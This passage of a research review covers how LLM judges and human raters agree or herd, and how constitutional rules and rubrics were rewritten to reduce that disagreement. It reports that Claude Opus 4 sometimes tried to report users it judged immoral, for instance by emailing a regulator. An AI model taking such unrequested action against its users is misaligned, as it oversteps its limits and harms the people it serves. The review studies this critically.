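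Seeing a peer's answer can sway language models too. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, had a model answer multiple-choice questions, then answer again after seeing a peer's answer chosen by the researchers. The model changed its answer 48% of the time on average when the peer gave the answer it had ranked second, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer it had ranked last. It was most likely to switch when its confidence in its first answer was low and its confidence in the peer's answer was already fairly high.

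The rate also varied with the type of question. When the peer gave the second-ranked answer, it was 9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but 69% on GlobalOpinionQA, whose survey questions have no correct answer. Close calls under a written principle probably fall between the two. The peer's supposed status had a small effect. The model changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high-school diploma, though the peer's answer was the same.

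Following the second-ranked answer reduced accuracy on factual questions. The design made this likely, because whenever a model's first choice is right, its second choice must be wrong. Herding was not always harmful, since in larger groups the setup with the most switching also had the highest group accuracy. Newer models may also be less easily swayed. In the refund experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no general tendency to follow the precedents' labels.

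### Experts who saw suggestions

Experts should be harder to sway, since they have better evidence of their own. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) tested this with five experts in medicine and four in teaching. The experts read students' explanations of how they had diagnosed a fictional patient or pupil, and marked where the student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. Three of the medical experts and two of the teaching experts saw suggestions from a trained model. The others were a control group and never saw any.

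The suggestions were mediocre, and the experts accepted only slightly more than half of them. In teaching, average alpha was 0.75 among the experts who saw suggestions and 0.69 in the control group, although the two groups had started out almost equal. In medicine the figures were 0.66 and 0.63, excluding one phase in which a control annotator's labels deviated sharply. An expert with suggestions agreed with a control expert about as much as two control experts agreed with each other. Schulz and colleagues concluded that any bias was negligible.

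Their data do show some bias, however. While the experts in the suggestion group saw suggestions, their alpha with the model was about 0.1 higher than the control group's. Before the experiment, the difference was −0.02 in medicine and +0.03 in teaching. In medicine, a smaller difference persisted in later phases when the experts no longer saw suggestions. The suggestions therefore seem to have changed the experts' labels a little, but not enough to distinguish these experts from their colleagues.

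Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) found a larger shift in *Closing the Loop*, where 11 annotators with varying expertise decided whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw explanations from GPT-3.5 that highlighted telling words but didn't give an explicit label. The share of posts on which all annotators agreed was 8 percentage points higher with explanations. Four people labelled the posts both ways, and their majority label matched GPT's on 87% of posts with explanations and 78.5% without.

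Legal expertise did not clearly protect annotators from being influenced by GPT's explanations. Two legal experts who saw the explanations matched GPT on 92% of posts, while two who did not see them matched it on 77.5%. With only two people in each group, the gap could reflect individual differences. But the researchers had instructed GPT to favour "sponsored" in uncertain cases, and annotators who saw its explanations labelled more posts as sponsored (60% instead of 55%). They may have caught more hidden advertising or adopted the bias that this instruction gave GPT.

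The clearest accuracy check covered only posts with an open disclosure, such as the hashtag #ad. Accuracy on these easy cases rose from 91% to 94%, but Bertaglia and colleagues could not tell which group labelled the other posts more accurately.

### A trial that found no herding

The strongest evidence against herding comes from a trial by Stelmakh and colleagues at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there score a paper independently and then discuss it. If reviewers herd, the first to speak should pull the decision towards their own opinion. The researchers chose 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For 755 of them, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other 789 the least favourable.

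The requests worked well enough for a fair test. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, the opposite of what herding would produce. The difference could be due to chance, and the 95% interval includes an advantage of at most about one percentage point from a favourable opening.

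The reviewers still influenced one another. The spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth in both groups, while the average score hardly changed. Reviewers moved toward the middle of their original scores, regardless of who spoke first.

Speaking first may have given ICML reviewers little advantage, partly because everyone could already read one another's full reviews as well as their scores. A cascade depends on people seeing choices without the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see all the earlier evidence, enough contrary evidence will eventually overturn a wrong consensus.

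But seeing reasons isn't always a safeguard. In the news study, GPT's longer explanations seem to have swayed participants more than its short ones, and Cho and colleagues found that language models switched answers most often when peers gave reasons. The ICML reviews came from several people who had each read the paper, whereas the news participants saw one model's argument for its own label. More reasons from the same source may make an answer more persuasive without adding an independent reading.

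Stelmakh and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have been anchored to the opinions they had already submitted. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the news study also committed to an answer first and still moved towards GPT's. How strongly people held their initial views may matter more. Reviewers had studied a whole paper in their own field, while the news participants had read a short excerpt and agreed only slightly better than chance. This explanation fits both the cascade model and Cho and colleagues' finding that less confident models switch more often.

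Even without herding, reviewers who come to agree may not become more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but not between reviewers from different pairs. If the discussions had helped everyone find the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

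A developer could run a similar test by giving groups of raters different files of precedents, each built independently from the same principle. If agreement rose within the groups but not between them, each group would probably have converged on whatever its own file contained. A rise between groups would be better evidence that the raters had come to understand the principle, though all the groups could still share the same misreading.

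## Rules rewritten until their interpreters agreed

A developer can also reword a principle until raters stop disagreeing about it, rather than keep the wording and guide the raters with precedents. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) automated this approach. They measured how much a panel of "reasonable interpreters" disagreed about rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude, then had a language model rewrite five of the most disputed rules. Disagreement fell close to zero, but at least one rewritten rule requires noticeably less than the original.

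The researchers had good reasons to want consistency. In Constitutional AI, the training method for which Anthropic wrote that earlier constitution, a model revises its own answers according to a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and those judgments guide further training. If the judge takes "harm" to mean only physical injury in one case but includes damaged reputations in the next, the trained model learns from both readings. A different judge could produce a different model from the same text. Courts have the same problem, but they have appeals, binding precedents and records of what legislators intended. He and colleagues argue that AI training has no comparable safeguards.

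Nadeem, He and colleagues suspect that the problem has already affected a deployed model. One of Anthropic's principles favoured responses that were "less risky for humanity in the long run", and Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users whose behaviour it judged egregiously immoral. In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, a blog post about the research, they suggest that a model could see emailing a regulator about a faked clinical trial as a logical way to follow that principle. They concede in the paper that a causal link is hard to establish, but the concern doesn't depend on this example. When Zhang and colleagues checked why their three judges disagreed about OpenAI's Model Spec, they found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of its principles, not from oversights.

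### The entropy objective

In He and colleagues' framework, an interpreter reads a conversation and decides whether the AI's response complies with the rules. Each interpreter follows a reading strategy, which counts as reasonable if it relies on the text, has some legal or practical justification and leads to coherent reasoning. The interpreters' disagreement on conversation s under ruleset C, written D<sub>C</sub>(s), is the entropy of their verdicts.

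The aim is to find the ruleset

C* = arg min<sub>C</sub> [ max<sub>s</sub> D<sub>C</sub>(s) + λΩ(C) ]

The first term is the entropy on the conversation that divides the interpreters most. Ω penalizes undesirable rulesets, such as those that are very long or stray far from the original wording, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The experiments used a simpler version that handled one rule at a time and averaged entropy over many conversations.

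Like the other agreement measures, the entropy term doesn't measure whether a verdict is correct. The rule "Your response must contain at least one word" would score zero, the best possible score, because every response would pass. A rule requiring Latin verse would also score zero on any set of conversations where every response plainly failed. Only the penalty, or a person checking the result, can keep a rewritten rule close to the original's meaning.

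### One reading strategy for five models

He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and tested them on 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The judges were five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. Agreement was lowest on Rule 3, which requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". The five models were unanimous on that rule in only 6% of conversations.

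The way He et al. paraphrased Anthropic's principles may have caused some of this disagreement. Anthropic wrote the principles for comparing two responses, for instance by choosing the one that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". He et al. turned each comparison into a requirement that every response "must" meet. Two pasta recipes support equality equally well, so a judge using the original principle has no reason to prefer either one. Under the paraphrase, the judge has to decide whether a recipe that never mentions equality breaks the rule.

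To reduce disagreement without changing the rules, the researchers gave all five models the same reading strategy. They wrote 12 strategies based on the canons that US judges use to interpret statutes. Under "Narrow", the model applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under "Broad", it serves the purpose of the rule, even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten are more specific. Under "Omitted Case", for example, the model treats anything the text does not cover as outside the rule.

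The next table gives the average entropy for the five rules the models disagreed on most. With five judges, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97.

| Rule | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 21: minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
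| 46: show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 47: desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 54: prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

A shared strategy lowered average entropy in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, although many reductions were small. Some strategies also led the models to disagree about conversations on which they had previously agreed.

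Lower entropy under a strategy doesn't mean that the strategy is right for the rule. The pasta recipe, for example, probably breaks Rule 3 under Narrow, because it does not recognise a right to anything, but probably complies under Broad, because the rule was presumably meant to prevent discriminatory answers. If all five models followed their instructions perfectly, they would agree completely under either strategy, but their verdict under Narrow would be the opposite of their verdict under Broad.

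The paper's appendix shows that this conflict is common. Narrow and Broad were among the strategies that most often flipped the models' verdicts, and for many rules they were among those that disagreed most with each other. Yet both lowered entropy on Rule 21, Narrow from 0.59 to 0.47 and Broad to 0.40. These averages don't show how often the whole panel switched verdicts together. But a developer choosing between the two strategies by entropy alone would pick Broad for Rule 21 and Narrow for Rule 54, even though nothing in the rules themselves justifies reading one by its purpose and the other by its letter.

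Even when given no strategy, the models sided with Broad on average where Narrow and Broad conflicted, but most leaned toward Narrow on a few rules, including one against toxicity, racism and sexism. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for training that is consistent with "both its letter and its underlying spirit". Neither strategy quite matches this, because Narrow forbids the judge to look for the spirit and Broad lets the spirit override the letter.

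### Two ways to rewrite a rule

For the rewriting experiment, He and colleagues replaced the five models with one, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation once with each of 12 strategies. They treated each strategy as an interpreter and picked the five rules on which the 12 interpreters disagreed most.

Changing the panel changed which rules looked ambiguous. Rule 3, the most disputed rule among the five models, was the most stable of all 56 when Qwen applied different strategies to it, so it was not selected for rewriting. Rule 2, on torture, and Rule 5, on freedom of thought and religion, were among the least disputed between models but among the most disputed between strategies. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that a defect in a text produces no observable disagreement if models happen to resolve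 it in the same way.

He and colleagues tried two methods of rewriting. In the prompt-based method, they gave a smaller Qwen model a rule and three conversations that had divided the interpreters, and had it write ten revisions. They kept the revision with the lowest average entropy on 100 other such conversations and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement fell below 0.01. They instructed the model to preserve the rule's core intent, but chose among the ten revisions by entropy alone.

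The other method used reinforcement learning. The small model proposed revisions and learned from a reward that combined agreement with closeness to the original text:

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

Edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers trained some versions of the model on a single rule and one version on all five.

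The penalty discourages long rewrites, but the number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Adding "not" to "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" reverses the rule but changes only four characters in about 60. The reward would fall by roughly 0.013, and a drop in average entropy of less than 0.02 would offset that.

The final test used the 5,000 WildChat conversations, which the researchers had kept out of the rewriting process. Their selected revisions all came from the model trained on all five rules:

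| Rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| 4 | Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| 5 | Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
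| 42 | Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| 53 | Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions. When one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is 0.41, so an average of 0.016 could mean that one interpreter dissented on 4% of conversations and all 12 agreed on the rest.

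### From opposing torture to not condoning it

He et al. describe the change to Rule 2 in two incompatible ways. Their side-by-side list of rules gives "discourage and oppose" as the original and "not promote or condone" as the revision, which weakens the duty. In their discussion of the results, they reverse the order and say that the revision added a duty to denounce torture. The list is almost certainly right, because it matches the full set of 56 rules in the appendix, and iGuRu's *Anthropic published ethical values for artificial intelligence*, a news report on the 2023 constitution, quotes the principle as favouring the response that "most discourages and opposes torture".

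Drafters can tell these duties apart. Anthropic (2023) based a separate constitution on proposals and votes from about 1,000 Americans. One of its rules is to choose the response that "least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty". Suppose a student asks for a summary of the debate over whether torture yields reliable information, and the model gives a neutral one. The summary complies with the revised rule because it doesn't condone torture, but on a plain reading it breaks the original because it doesn't oppose torture either.

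Disagreement may have fallen because the duty became weaker. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture, so a judge using any of the strategies would find that nearly every response avoids promoting it. Rules 4 and 5 also changed from positive duties to prohibitions. He and colleagues noticed that the most stable of the 56 rules tended to be narrow prohibitions, such as the one against threatening or aggressive responses.

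The 12 interpreters may agree on the revised Rule 53 for the opposite reason. A pasta recipe plainly does not "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity", so they may now agree that it fails. The entropy would be near zero whether they all passed the recipe or all failed it.

The version that the new Rule 2 replaced had already distorted Anthropic's principle. Anthropic only required the model to prefer whichever of two responses opposed torture more. It did not require every response, such as a recipe, to denounce torture. In most conversations, the new rule is probably closer to what Anthropic wanted than the researchers' paraphrase was. But it loses some of the original meaning when torture is the subject, and those are the conversations someone would write such a rule for.

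The prompt-based method produced a much stranger revision of Rule 53. The revision replaced the aim of minimising long-term risks for humanity with a requirement that a response "include at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme" that taught positive behaviour. He and colleagues explain that this method sometimes tailored a rule to the examples in the prompt. The revision still makes sense as a way of lowering entropy, because almost anyone can tell whether a response contains a song. Few responses contain one, so the interpreters could agree that nearly every response broke the rule.

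### The seven-person review

A person reading the song rule would notice the problem at once, and He and colleagues did ask people to check. Seven annotators compared each revision with the original and answered whether the meaning had shifted substantially. They scored a revision 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The averages were:

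| Rule | Prompt-based | Trained on that rule | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 42 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 53 | −0.86 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

A revision passed if its average score was above zero and a majority of annotators gave it a 1. The averages imply that only six annotators scored Rule 5 and five scored Rule 42. He and colleagues write that the prompt-based method failed both checks. It failed on four of the five rules, but its revision of Rule 4 passed both checks. For the song, six annotators saw a significant change in meaning and one was unsure.

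The edit-distance penalty seems to have helped, but the two methods also differed in other ways, and the penalty did not always work. The model trained only on Rule 53 replaced "minimize long-term risks for humanity" with "prioritize long-term consequences for humanity". That edit is short but drops the idea of risk, and the annotators rejected it.

All five revisions from the model trained on every rule passed. The new torture rule scored lowest. Four or five annotators found its meaning mostly preserved, and one or two found a significant change. All seven annotators had accepted another revision, which required a response to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture. He et al. selected the version with lower entropy.

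The annotators approved both versions, which is a reason to doubt the review. The neutral summary of the torture debate breaks a rule that requires explicit condemnation but complies with a rule against condoning torture, yet a majority judged that each rule preserved the original's meaning. People who compare two sentences in the abstract may miss differences that would be obvious if they applied both to the same conversation. The annotators also compared each revision with the researchers' paraphrase rather than with Anthropic's principle, and nobody from Anthropic took part in the review as the drafter.

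He and colleagues limit their claims to what this evidence supports. They state that their method "does not guarantee alignment with the rulemaker's intent" and leave constraints based on intent to future work. They also recommend human review at the end of any rewriting process.

### Treating disagreement as a question for the drafter

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to the goal of agreement itself. They argue that models' disagreement about what benefits humanity may reflect several defensible moral positions, and that He and colleagues treat it as noise. They say it might have been "more troubling" if all the models had agreed, because that would suggest that only one reading was possible.

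This objection is partly unfair to He and colleagues, who accept that ambiguity can be a legitimate choice and that reasonable decision-makers sometimes value it. Some of the disagreement may also have had little to do with moral values. Judges who split over whether a recipe shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit" may only differ on whether the rule applies to recipes. But the objection does apply to the formula, which treats all disagreement as a flaw, even when a rule leaves a question open on purpose. Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains its reasons, because specific rules, though more predictable and easier to test, can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

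A developer can use the same measurements and still have a person decide the wording. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had models from different companies label conversations under written definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. When the models disagreed, an AI tool traced the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a correction. A person then decided what the category should cover and accepted, changed or rejected the draft. With a short definition, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed in 24.1 per thousand WildChat conversations about whether the user intended harassment. With the full definition of over 300 lines, they disagreed in one per thousand.

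Berlin and Swanda required models from different companies because models from one family share biases, so agreement among them "does not signal that the constitution is unambiguous". The near-zero entropies for the rewritten rules came from a single model. Human control also has limits, as Berlin and Swanda report that some of the AI tool's suggested corrections still misled the people who reviewed them.

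## Clearer rubrics that raised consensus among AI judges

He and colleagues had people compare the old and new wording of each rule, but did not compare the models' verdicts with human ones. Han and Kim (2026) made that comparison for a similar procedure in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had a model reword the parts of rubrics (written scoring criteria) that five LLM judges applied most differently. Agreement among the judges then clearly rose on one of three datasets, but the study did not detect a gain in their agreement with people on any of the three.

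### Finding and rewriting the disputed clauses

The three datasets came with written guidelines and human labels. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts scored 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In HealthBench, physicians decided whether a chatbot's answers to medical questions met written criteria. In USR, annotators rated conversational replies on six qualities.

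An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each SummEval and USR rubric into short clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria served as clauses without splitting. The five judges were three Claude models, a small GPT model and a small Gemini model. On a fifth of the items, each judge marked every clause as pass, fail or not applicable and gave a reason. The procedure then ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. For example, when three judges pass an item and two fail it, six of the ten pairs differ.

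The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half of the rubric's clauses. Its input included the items that had divided the judges and the judges' reasons. If all five judges had passed one item under a clause and failed another, the procedure attached both items to the clause as examples, up to two pairs per clause. The labels on these examples come from the judges themselves, so a misreading that all five shared would go straight into the new rubric. The judges then scored the remaining items. Han and Kim used the human labels only to evaluate the result.

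A before-and-after comparison alone would not show whether the choice of clauses to rewrite matters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that adding examples and context to a rubric tended to bring models closer to human scores. On one essay question, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five criteria, although it lowered Llama's on three. Han and Kim therefore included a control, in which the same editor followed the same instructions to rewrite an equal number of clauses, chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. If the control raised agreement just as much, the search for disputed clauses would have added nothing.

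SummEval's coherence and relevance rubrics had four clauses each, and the procedure selected two, so the control had to use the other two rather than a random pair. The control mostly shows what happens when a model rewrites clauses that judges already apply fairly consistently.

### Results on the three datasets

The table gives differences with 95% intervals. Alpha measures agreement among the five judges. The match with people is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by an accuracy score, macro F1, for HealthBench. A perfect match scores 1 on either measure.

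| | Alpha, compared with original | Alpha, compared with control | Match with people, compared with original | Match with people, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.022 (−0.043 to 0.000) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | −0.007 (−0.027 to 0.013) |
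| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | −0.012 (−0.025 to 0.001) |

On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646 when the editor rewrote the disputed clauses, but it was 0.572 in the control. Rewording and examples were therefore not enough by themselves, and the disagreements identified clauses the judges read differently. The judges' match with the experts hardly changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494.

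HealthBench was a limited test of the procedure, because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, covering 15% of the judgments, and none of the five had a suitable pair of examples. The match with physicians fell by 0.023, but the decrease was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for running nine tests (p = 0.155). On USR, alpha rose by less than 0.05, the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count.

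Rewording a criterion may also do little to reduce disagreement about medical answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and that the criterion they were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

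On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly less when the disputed clauses were rewritten than when the control clauses were rewritten. But the intervals for all three differences include zero, SummEval's only barely, so chance could explain the pattern.

### What the SummEval result leaves open

The SummEval interval for the match with experts allows a loss of 0.037 or a gain of 0.021, and Han and Kim warn that it is not evidence of no change. A modest benefit would have been hard to see. They compared the experts with the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging already cancels much of the judges' individual noise. If that noise is independent, the reliability of the average is

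5α / (1 + 4α)

which is 0.87 at the original alpha and 0.90 at the new one. A correlation with an outside standard grows with the square root of reliability, so it would rise by less than 2%, or about 0.01 here. This is only a rough guide, since the study used a rank correlation. But even if all the new agreement came from judges making fewer random mistakes, the study could easily have missed the improvement. It counts more heavily against a large shift by the whole panel towards the experts' reading.

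The comparison with the original rubric also combines two changes. Presenting the rubric as a list of clauses, before any rewriting, lowered the match with experts from 0.501 to 0.480, and rewriting the disputed clauses then raised it to 0.494. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the rewriting may have helped a little while the list format hurt.

A better match with experts would not necessarily mean a better reading of the rubric. Fabbri and colleagues report that agreement among the three experts was 0.41 after they scored the summaries separately. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they rechecked large disagreements and could see one another's scores. Seeing those scores may have helped them catch careless mistakes, or it may have drawn them towards one another for the same reasons that raters herd. The choice of reference panel also matters. Narayanan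 (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with these experts' scores, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of crowd workers who had rated the same summaries.

One of the summaries shows how judges can depart from the expert scores without misreading the rubric. It describes a guard slipping on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace and names the tourist who filmed it. Under the relevance rubric, a summary should include "only important information", and the experts gave this one 5 out of 5. Suppose the judges had split over the tourist's name, and the editor had added a rule excluding the names of bystanders. The judges would then agree more with one another and less with the experts. But the word "important" isn't specific enough to settle whether the name belongs, so the new rule would be a convention rather than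 a misreading.

Sometimes a criterion's wording is enough to show which verdict is correct, without a panel of physicians. One HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim tested it on an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna wrongly passed the answer. Haiku did so even though its explanation correctly stated that the answer should fail. Han and Kim describe this as the kind of problem their procedure is meant to find, but it can do so only if other judges get the answer right. This criterion was not among the five that the procedure selected.

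### Agreement on features that people do not weigh

Han and Kim suggest that the procedure finds ambiguous clauses but doesn't show which reading the annotators held. The editor has to pick a reading, and may pick one that suits the judges but not the annotators. The editor was a Claude model, like three of the five judges, which may have made this more likely. Han and Kim cite two earlier papers as evidence that LLM judges can share a standard that people don't.

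Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The average correlations between pairs of raters were:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

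If judges and people were all measuring the same thing with some noise, a judge and a person should correlate about as well as two judges or two people do. For linguistic acceptability, that correlation would be about 0.36, but it was actually 0.207. The judges must therefore be agreeing on something different from what the people agree on. The gap between the expected and actual correlations was much smaller for task quality, the only one of the three rubrics with checkable requirements.

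Adding judges has limited benefit because averaging cancels their separate errors but leaves the ones they share. Mukherjee and colleagues treat each set of scores as a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the correlation between the scores, so a smaller angle means a closer match. For linguistic acceptability, the average of all five judges was 67.6° from the human reference, compared with 64.4° for a single person. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives 66.5°. For hallucinations, the unlimited panel comes within a degree of the single person's angle, and for task quality, two judges were enough to do better than a single person.

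Hossain and colleagues calculated that their main set of ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, because the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21 (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5).

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, propose that judges converge on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In their main example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its presentation, but missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021. Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant background knowledge and a new rubric before scoring. Claude 4.5 Opus lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 9.9. The scores diverged because two of the three judges had noticed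 serious problems.

Across the essays, reports and other texts written by two models, the same method lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. This drop is harder to interpret than the result for the pitch, because the judges were also using new rubrics. Shared headings alone can produce a lot of agreement. Judges' scores correlated at about 0.24 when they devised their rubrics independently, and at about 0.62 when they wrote their own criteria under the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure". Song and colleagues had no human labels, so they cannot say which scores were more accurate.

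An AI judge's ratings can correlate weakly with people's partly because the people disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators rated the comprehensiveness of analyses of human rights cases. The judges agreed with each other more than the annotators did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the annotators' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. When annotators agree this little, even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average, by the same reliability formula.

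These papers make Han and Kim's explanation plausible but don't test it. Mukherjee and colleagues make no causal claim and say that noisy labels or ambiguous items could also explain why the gap depends on the rubric. Neither they nor Song and colleagues measured what happens when a model clarifies disputed clauses. A direct test would be to ask the SummEval experts how they had understood each clause and compare their answers with the editor's version.

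### Dropping disputed items instead

A different use of the same signal did bring judges closer to people. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, dropped the rubric items on which judges disagreed and left the wording of the others alone. They score each item as

(1 + number of outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of outputs)

and keep it if the result is at least 0.80. An item with full agreement on 17 of 20 outputs scores 0.82 and stays, while one with 16 of 20 scores 0.77 and goes. The selection uses no human labels.

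Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 legal tasks from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for which practising attorneys had applied the rubrics to model-written documents. Agreement between the AI judges' majority verdict and the attorneys' labels rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

Filtering can produce such a rise without improving any verdict. Suppose the judges match the attorneys 90% of the time on 70 plain items and 50% of the time on 30 disputed ones, or 78% overall. Dropping the disputed items raises the match to 90%, although no verdict has changed. Rewriting carries a risk that filtering doesn't, because it keeps all 100 items and has to settle how the disputed ones are read. If every judge adopts the attorneys' reading of those 30, the match rises to 93%, but if they all adopt the opposite reading, it falls to 63%.

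Filtering reduces coverage. Chen and colleagues do not report how many legal items remained, but the filter removed more than half of the items in two sets of financial tasks. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, which needs only enough items to rank systems, but a developer who stopped scoring the disputed clauses of a constitution would lose guidance on close cases.

Agreement among judges also did not reliably identify the legal items on which they matched people. The correlation between agreement among judges and their agreement with people was only 0.127, and the judges still gave passing verdicts 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 47% in the human labels. Chen and colleagues call consistent application of an item "necessary but not sufficient" for experts to endorse it.

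The human labels also differed between the two studies. SummEval's experts rated their overall impressions on a five-point scale, whereas the attorneys checked specific criteria one at a time, which may leave less room for judges and people to weigh different things. The attorneys' labels are arguably the better test of whether a judge follows a text, though they are a poor guide to overall quality. Yang and colleagues had a model write each document at three intended levels of quality. Rubric scores recovered that order much less well than direct comparisons between documents did (an average rank correlation of 0.15 against 0.91).

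A fair comparison would apply filtering and rewriting to the same rubrics, use the same judges, and report how often the judges agree with people, separately for the plain and the disputed items. If rewriting raised that agreement on the disputed items, it would be evidence that the editor had found the annotators' reading. Filtering cannot produce that evidence, because it removes those items from the score.

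## Two studies in which past judgments raised accuracy

Past judgments can improve raters' accuracy as well as their agreement. The best evidence comes from two studies, one of online moderation and toxicity ratings and the other of privacy violations by AI agents. Both measured accuracy against reference labels, so what the improvement means depends on who set those labels.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had raters decide cases from past decisions instead of written rules. Software first retrieved the 15 past cases whose wording was closest in meaning to that of the new case. The rater then marked each one as a precedent if its circumstances were similar enough to support the same decision, or as not applicable if they weren't. The most common decision among the precedents became the decision in the new case, and the most similar precedent broke any tie.

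These precedents are binding because the rater chooses which ones apply but must accept the result. Suppose a rater picks four precedents for a comment, three marked "remove" and one marked "keep". The decision is "remove", even if the rater would have kept the comment. If the rater rejects all 15 past cases, the decision follows the most similar one. With non-binding precedents, the rater reads the past cases and then decides freely.

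A wrong past decision counts as much as a right one, which matters because some models follow wrong labels, as Yao and colleagues found.

### Binding and non-binding precedents

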